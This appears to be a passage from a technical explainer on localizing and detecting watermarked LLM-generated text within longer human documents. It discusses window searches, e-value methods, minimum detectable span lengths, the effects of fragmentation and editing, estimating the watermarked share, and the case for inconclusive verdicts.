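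Choosing what to test next based on earlier results would normally invalidate a p-value, so BELL uses e-values instead. An e-value is like the return on a one-dollar bet that, if the text has no watermark, returns at most one dollar on average. BELL multiplies the returns within each block. In unwatermarked text, the expected product stays at or below one dollar however BELL chooses the next token, so a large product is evidence of a watermark. With 40 blocks of equal length, BELL would mark a single block only if its dollar had grown to $800.

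In 4,096-token documents with five watermarked regions of 160 to 240 tokens, BELL found 90% of the watermarked tokens after scoring 21% to 23% of the document. WinMax, WaterSeeker and AOL needed to score 80% to 89%, but they were designed to score every token, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to a limit on how many they could score. Skipping tokens helps mainly when scoring each one takes a lot of computation. A red-green detector needs only a quick calculation per token, so skipping tokens saves it little time.

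BELL also limits a different kind of error. It keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of marked text that is unwatermarked, at or below 5%. Any text it marks in a fully human-written document is a false discovery, so it can mark text in up to 5% of such documents and still meet the guarantee, although the observed rate may be much lower.

### Marking passages in practice

Highlighting watermarked passages requires a reliable test for each window, which not every deployed watermark's detector provides. Google's SynthID-Text can use either a z-test, which has a controlled false positive rate, or a Bayesian detector, which is trained on example texts to estimate the probability that a text is watermarked. Sander and colleagues argue that the Bayesian detector is unsuitable for window searches because its probabilities depend on the examples and come with no controlled false positive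 rate. Without that rate, the results can't be corrected for the number of windows tested.

Even when the test is sound, the highlighting can be less certain than the detection. TextSeal applies its corrections only when testing whether a document contains watermarked text. Once it detects some, it drops the corrections and highlights every token whose smoothed score is high enough, because the full corrections would discard short fragments. The false positive rate therefore applies to the document as a whole, so a highlighted sentence may still be human-written.

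## How little watermarked text can still be found?

A window search can find a watermarked span when the span's own score reaches the detection threshold. If a fraction g of its tokens are green, a span of L tokens has an expected z-score of (g − γ)√L / √(γ(1−γ)). Setting this equal to a threshold z gives the shortest span that reaches the threshold on average:

L = z²γ(1−γ) / (g − γ)²

In the worked example, where γ is 0.25 and g is 0.5, this simplifies to L = 3z². A threshold of z = 4 requires 48 tokens, or about two sentences. But a search over many windows needs a higher threshold, and a whole-document test needs more watermarked tokens as the human text grows. The table shows how many watermarked tokens each method requires at a false positive rate of 1% per document, with a Bonferroni correction for the window search.

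| Document length | Whole-document test | Search of every window |
|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | 99 | 85 |
| 10,000 tokens | 403 | 117 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 4,030 | 171 |

When the document becomes 100 times longer, the whole-document test needs 10 times as many watermarked tokens. The window search needs only about 27 more watermarked tokens for each tenfold increase in length, so added human text weakens it very little.

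A span of the listed length is detected about half the time, because its score is about as likely to fall below the expected score as above it. For a 95% chance of detection in a 10,000-token document, the window search needs about 200 watermarked tokens and the whole-document test about 690. The window figures use the normal approximation, which is too optimistic for short windows. With exact binomial probabilities, 117 tokens becomes about 140, and 85 becomes about 101, which removes the search's advantage in a 600-token document. Calibrating on human text would lower these numbers somewhat.

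Watermark strength matters more than document length. If only 37.5% of the span's tokens are green, the surplus over chance is half as large. In a 10,000-token document, the whole-document test then needs a span twice as long, about 810 tokens, while the window search needs one four times as long, about 470 tokens. At a green rate of 31%, the whole-document test can detect a shorter span than the window search can, about 1,600 tokens compared with almost 1,900.

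### Several short fragments

A window search can miss a watermarked passage that has been split into short spans. In the CP-3-10% setting, for example, each 33-token watermarked span in a 1,000-token document has an expected score of 3.3, below the Bonferroni threshold of about 5.5 for a document of that length.

Each fragment also loses its first few scores at the boundary with human text. According to *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026), SynthID-Text generally uses the four preceding tokens to score each token, so a 33-token span has only 29 useful scores. Edits inside a span do more damage, because replacing one token makes its own score and the next four unusable. If each token has a 10% chance of replacement, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the scores remain usable, and the span must be almost three times as long to reach the same expected z-score.

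Sander and colleagues tested dilution and fragmentation by placing 400 watermarked tokens in unwatermarked Wikipedia text. They generated the watermarked answers at temperature 1.0 to strengthen the signal. With all 400 tokens in one block, the whole-document test did not reach a p-value of 0.01 in documents longer than about 4,000 tokens. TextSeal's ensemble, which combines that test with its window searches, still gave a p-value below 0.0001 when the document was 12,000 tokens long and 3.3% watermarked.

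They then split the 400 tokens into equal fragments inside an 8,000-token document. The whole-document p-value stayed near 0.1 regardless of the number of fragments. The ensemble detected the watermark in up to three fragments but performed worse with five, of about 80 tokens each. They did not test four, so the limit in this setting lies between 80 and 133 tokens per fragment.

A rough calculation explains the difference between three and five windows. If the whole-document p-value is 0.01 at 4,000 tokens, the 400 watermarked tokens alone should have a z-score of about 7.4 and a p-value near 10⁻¹³. TextSeal's correction for choosing three windows out of about 480 multiplies that p-value by roughly 300 million, which raises it to 0.00003. For five windows the multiplier is about 3 trillion, which raises it to 0.3.

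In one of the paper's theoretical examples, Sander and colleagues estimate that 800 watermarked tokens in five fragments could be detected confidently in a 100,000-token document, if each watermarked token scored 1.2 on average and each human token 1. Their estimate leaves out constant factors. Together, the 800 tokens have a p-value of about 1 in 20 million, but the same correction, for choosing five windows out of several thousand, multiplies it by more than 10¹⁷, so the ensemble would almost certainly miss them.

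Longer fragments are much easier to find. Zhao and colleagues placed three 300-token Gumbel-max passages in 6,000-token texts, and their locator AOL reached an average IoU of 0.80, about the same as for single passages. In their Unigram test with a single 300-token passage, GCD's detection rate stayed at about 73% in texts of up to 18,000 tokens. Two more lenient thresholds raised it to about 98% and 100%. The whole-document test found at most 4% of the passages in 3,000-token documents and none in documents of 9,000 tokens or more. GCD's thresholds were per segment, though, so its results don't show how detection would change at a constant false-alarm risk per document.

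### Surviving tokens scattered through the text

Heavy rewriting may leave no watermarked span at all, only scattered tokens that still carry a signal. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, worked out when a detector can still tell such a text from a human one. They describe a document of n tokens with two exponents:

- The share of tokens that keep their watermark shrinks in proportion to n^(−p), so a larger p means fewer survivors.
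- The probability that the model picks anything other than its most likely next token shrinks in proportion to n^(−q), so a larger q means more predictable text.

For the Gumbel-max watermark, the best possible test provably makes both error rates approach zero as n grows if q + 2p < 1. If q + 2p > 1, no test can do better than guessing. When q is 0, the boundary is at p = 1/2, so the number of surviving tokens must grow faster than √n. The theory leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't determine how many tokens a particular document needs.

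Most detectors add up the token scores. Li and colleagues proved that these tests need q + p < 1/2, which is stricter than the best test's condition whenever q is above 0. At q = 0.4, for example, a sum works for p up to 0.1, and the best test works for p up to 0.3. In a 10,000-token document, these values of p correspond to surviving shares of about 40% and 6%.

The best test requires the surviving share and the model's probabilities, which a detector usually doesn't have. The truncated goodness-of-fit test (Tr-GoF) reaches the same boundary without them. It converts each token's score into a p-value. In human text, about 1% of these should be below 0.01, 5% below 0.05 and so on. Tr-GoF compares the actual share with the expected share at every cutoff except the very smallest, and keeps the largest excess. In 10,000 tokens of human text, about 10 p-values should be below 0.001. If a document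 of that length has 30, the z-score at that cutoff is 6.3, even if the sum of the scores over all tokens looks ordinary.

Tr-GoF offers no advantage for a standard red-green watermark, because each token is either green or red and goodness-of-fit tests therefore reduce to counting green tokens (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*). For Gumbel-max text generated at a low temperature of 0.3, Tr-GoF did slightly worse than the best existing detector on unedited 200-token texts, missing 21% compared with 18.5%, but better at 400 tokens, missing 5.7% compared with 15.1%. He and colleagues found that goodness-of-fit tests benefit from the repetition common in low-temperature text, so some of this improvement may disappear in less repetitive text.

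Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, also found that the test that is better in theory is not always better in practice. They modified the red-green watermark by pairing each green list with a pseudo-random number, so that scores can take more than two values. In theory, as texts grow, a test similar to Tr-GoF should detect weaker signals than a test that sums the scores. In their simulations and experiments, though, the sum test was more robust, especially on short texts.

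None of these limits applies to a continuous pasted passage, because they assume that every position is equally likely to survive and that the test ignores token order. A window search uses that order. The number of tokens it needs grows only with the logarithm of the document's length, while the number of scattered tokens needed when q is 0 grows at least as fast as the square root of the length.

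### Detecting a watermark without locating it

A detector may be able to tell that a document contains watermarked tokens without being able to identify them. To study this, Blanchet and colleagues extended the 2024 model by letting the number of rare but possible next tokens grow in proportion to n^α. Rare tokens help the detector because a Gumbel-max watermark usually selects one only when that token's pseudo-random number is extremely high, which leaves strong evidence at that position.

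The table gives the conditions for three tasks. The last two apply to detectors that judge each position from its own score.

| Task | What it requires | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Telling whether any watermark survives | p + q < 1 and 2p + q < 1 + α |
| Discovery | Finding at least one surviving token, with a vanishing share of false marks | p + q < 1 and p < α |
| Classification | Finding nearly all surviving tokens, with a vanishing share of false marks | Never |

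With p = 0.4, q = 0.3 and α = 0.25, for instance, detection is possible but discovery is not. Discovery is always impossible when the vocabulary is fixed (α = 0). Every real model has a fixed vocabulary, but this limit is less serious than it sounds because Blanchet and colleagues use α to describe how vocabularies grow between model generations, such as from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 128,000 in Llama 3.

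Classification fails because many watermarked tokens have unremarkable scores. In the red-green example, suppose a detector marks every green token in a 10,000-token document that contains the 150-token passage. It marks half of the passage and a quarter of the human text, so 97% of the marked tokens are human-written. With Gumbel-max, a detector can use a higher score threshold, but then it misses more of the watermarked tokens.

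The passage as a whole may still be found despite this result. A window search scores 150 neighbouring tokens together, and their combined score of 7.1 is very unlikely to arise by chance, even though half of them are red. The exact edges of the passage remain somewhat uncertain because a few extra tokens hardly change the score. Blanchet and colleagues themselves suggest that detectors could do better on text with long continuous passages.

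The SPOT method targets scattered tokens. It tries a range of score thresholds and estimates how many human tokens would exceed each one by chance. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false marks is acceptable.

SPOT was tested on 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, after 10% to 40% of the tokens had been randomly replaced. At temperature 1, it found 43% of the surviving watermarked positions with a false positive rate of at most 5% per token. Its IoU was 0.32, compared with 0.14 for WISER and 0.02 for AOL, both designed for continuous passages. At temperature 0.5, SPOT and WISER both scored about 0.05. On continuous passages, WISER's IoU was at least 0.94. The results are hard to compare, but they show that localization is much easier when the watermarked tokens stay together.

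### Estimating the watermarked share

A university or publisher might want to know how much of a document a model wrote. With a red-green watermark, the number of green tokens isn't enough to work this out. If 25% of unwatermarked tokens are green, a document will be 31.25% green overall when 25% of its tokens are watermarked and half of those are green, but also when 12.5% are watermarked and 75% of those are green. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that the watermarked share is not identifiable in such schemes, meaning that different shares can produce exactly the same data. More text doesn't help unless the detector also knows how strong the watermark is.

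Gumbel-max scores contain more information. In human text, 5% of the pseudo-random numbers for the chosen tokens should be below 0.05, while watermarked tokens rarely have such low numbers. If a 1,000-token document has 30 tokens below 0.05 instead of the 50 expected in human text, about 60% of it is probably human-written and 40% watermarked. Random variation alone gives this estimate a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The paper's better estimators use all the scores and compare them with those of watermarked text from a similar open model.

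Even a perfect estimate of the watermarked share measures how much of the watermark survives, not how much of the text the model wrote. If each score depends on five tokens, changing one token can erase five scores, so the watermarked share falls faster than the share of words that came from the model. For pasted text, a window search avoids part of this problem by estimating the length of the passage directly. This also works for red-green watermarks if the passage is long enough to find.

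### Code and other predictable text

All of these minimum lengths increase when the model has little choice of words. Computer code is a common example, because syntax and previously defined names often determine the next token. Quotations, legal formulas and lists of facts also leave little choice.

Delbianco and colleagues give a formula for a simplified version of SynthID-Text with one tournament, in which the sampler draws two candidate tokens and keeps the one with the higher pseudo-random bit. The chosen token's bit is 1 with probability

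1/2 + (1 − C)/4

where C is the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same token. With two equally likely tokens, C is 0.5 and the probability is 0.625. If one token has a 99% probability, C is about 0.98 and the probability is only 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected without a watermark. The number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of this surplus, so text made up entirely of such predictable choices would have to be more than 600 times as long.

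TextSeal reduces the noise from predictable tokens by estimating how uncertain the model was at each position and giving more weight to positions with higher uncertainty. In Sander and colleagues' tests, this lowered the median p-value from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 1.6 million with a small auxiliary model, and to 1 in 160 million with the large model that wrote the text. The small model made detection about 16 times slower per token. Weighting can't recover a watermark where the next token was almost certain, so a 200-token block of code may remain undetectable even if unedited.

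### When the right answer is "inconclusive"

A yes-or-no detector will report most short or heavily diluted passages as unwatermarked. Delbianco and colleagues propose adding a third result, "inconclusive". Their procedure compares a document's score with two calibration sets, one of watermarked texts and one of unwatermarked texts, and calculates a p-value for each. If the score is plausible for only one set, the detector reports the watermark as supported or not supported. If it is plausible for both or neither, the result is inconclusive. A score that fits neither set may mean that the text differs from anything in the calibration data.

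In one simulation, the watermark's seed included the four preceding tokens. The detector was set to allow a 1% risk of finding a watermark in unwatermarked text and a 10% risk of ruling one out in watermarked text. After 10% of the tokens were randomly replaced, it detected the watermark in 24% of watermarked 200-token texts and 90% of watermarked 3,200-token texts. Results were inconclusive for two-thirds of the 200-token texts.

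That length matters because the EU's voluntary Code of Practice requires its signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. A provider can therefore meet the requirement with text so short that a detector can't reach a firm verdict after ordinary editing. The exact proportions may differ in practice, because the simulation used artificial word probabilities and only one tournament.

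Whether a verdict is safe depends on more than the length of the text. At 1,600 tokens with 15% of tokens replaced, 5% of the simulated results were inconclusive. That share rose to 52% when the text was more predictable and the watermark was half as strong.

The calibration texts also need to resemble the document being tested. When Delbianco and colleagues scored edited texts against a calibration set of unedited ones, the detector wrongly ruled out the watermark in 80% to almost 100% of cases, instead of the intended 10%. Copy-paste dilution, which they did not simulate, lowers whole-document scores in a similar way. If a university calibrated its detector on fully generated essays, the detector would therefore probably rule out the watermark confidently in a thesis with one pasted paragraph. If the calibration set instead contained long human documents with short watermarked spans, the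 scores of watermarked and unwatermarked documents would overlap, and the detector would return more inconclusive results.
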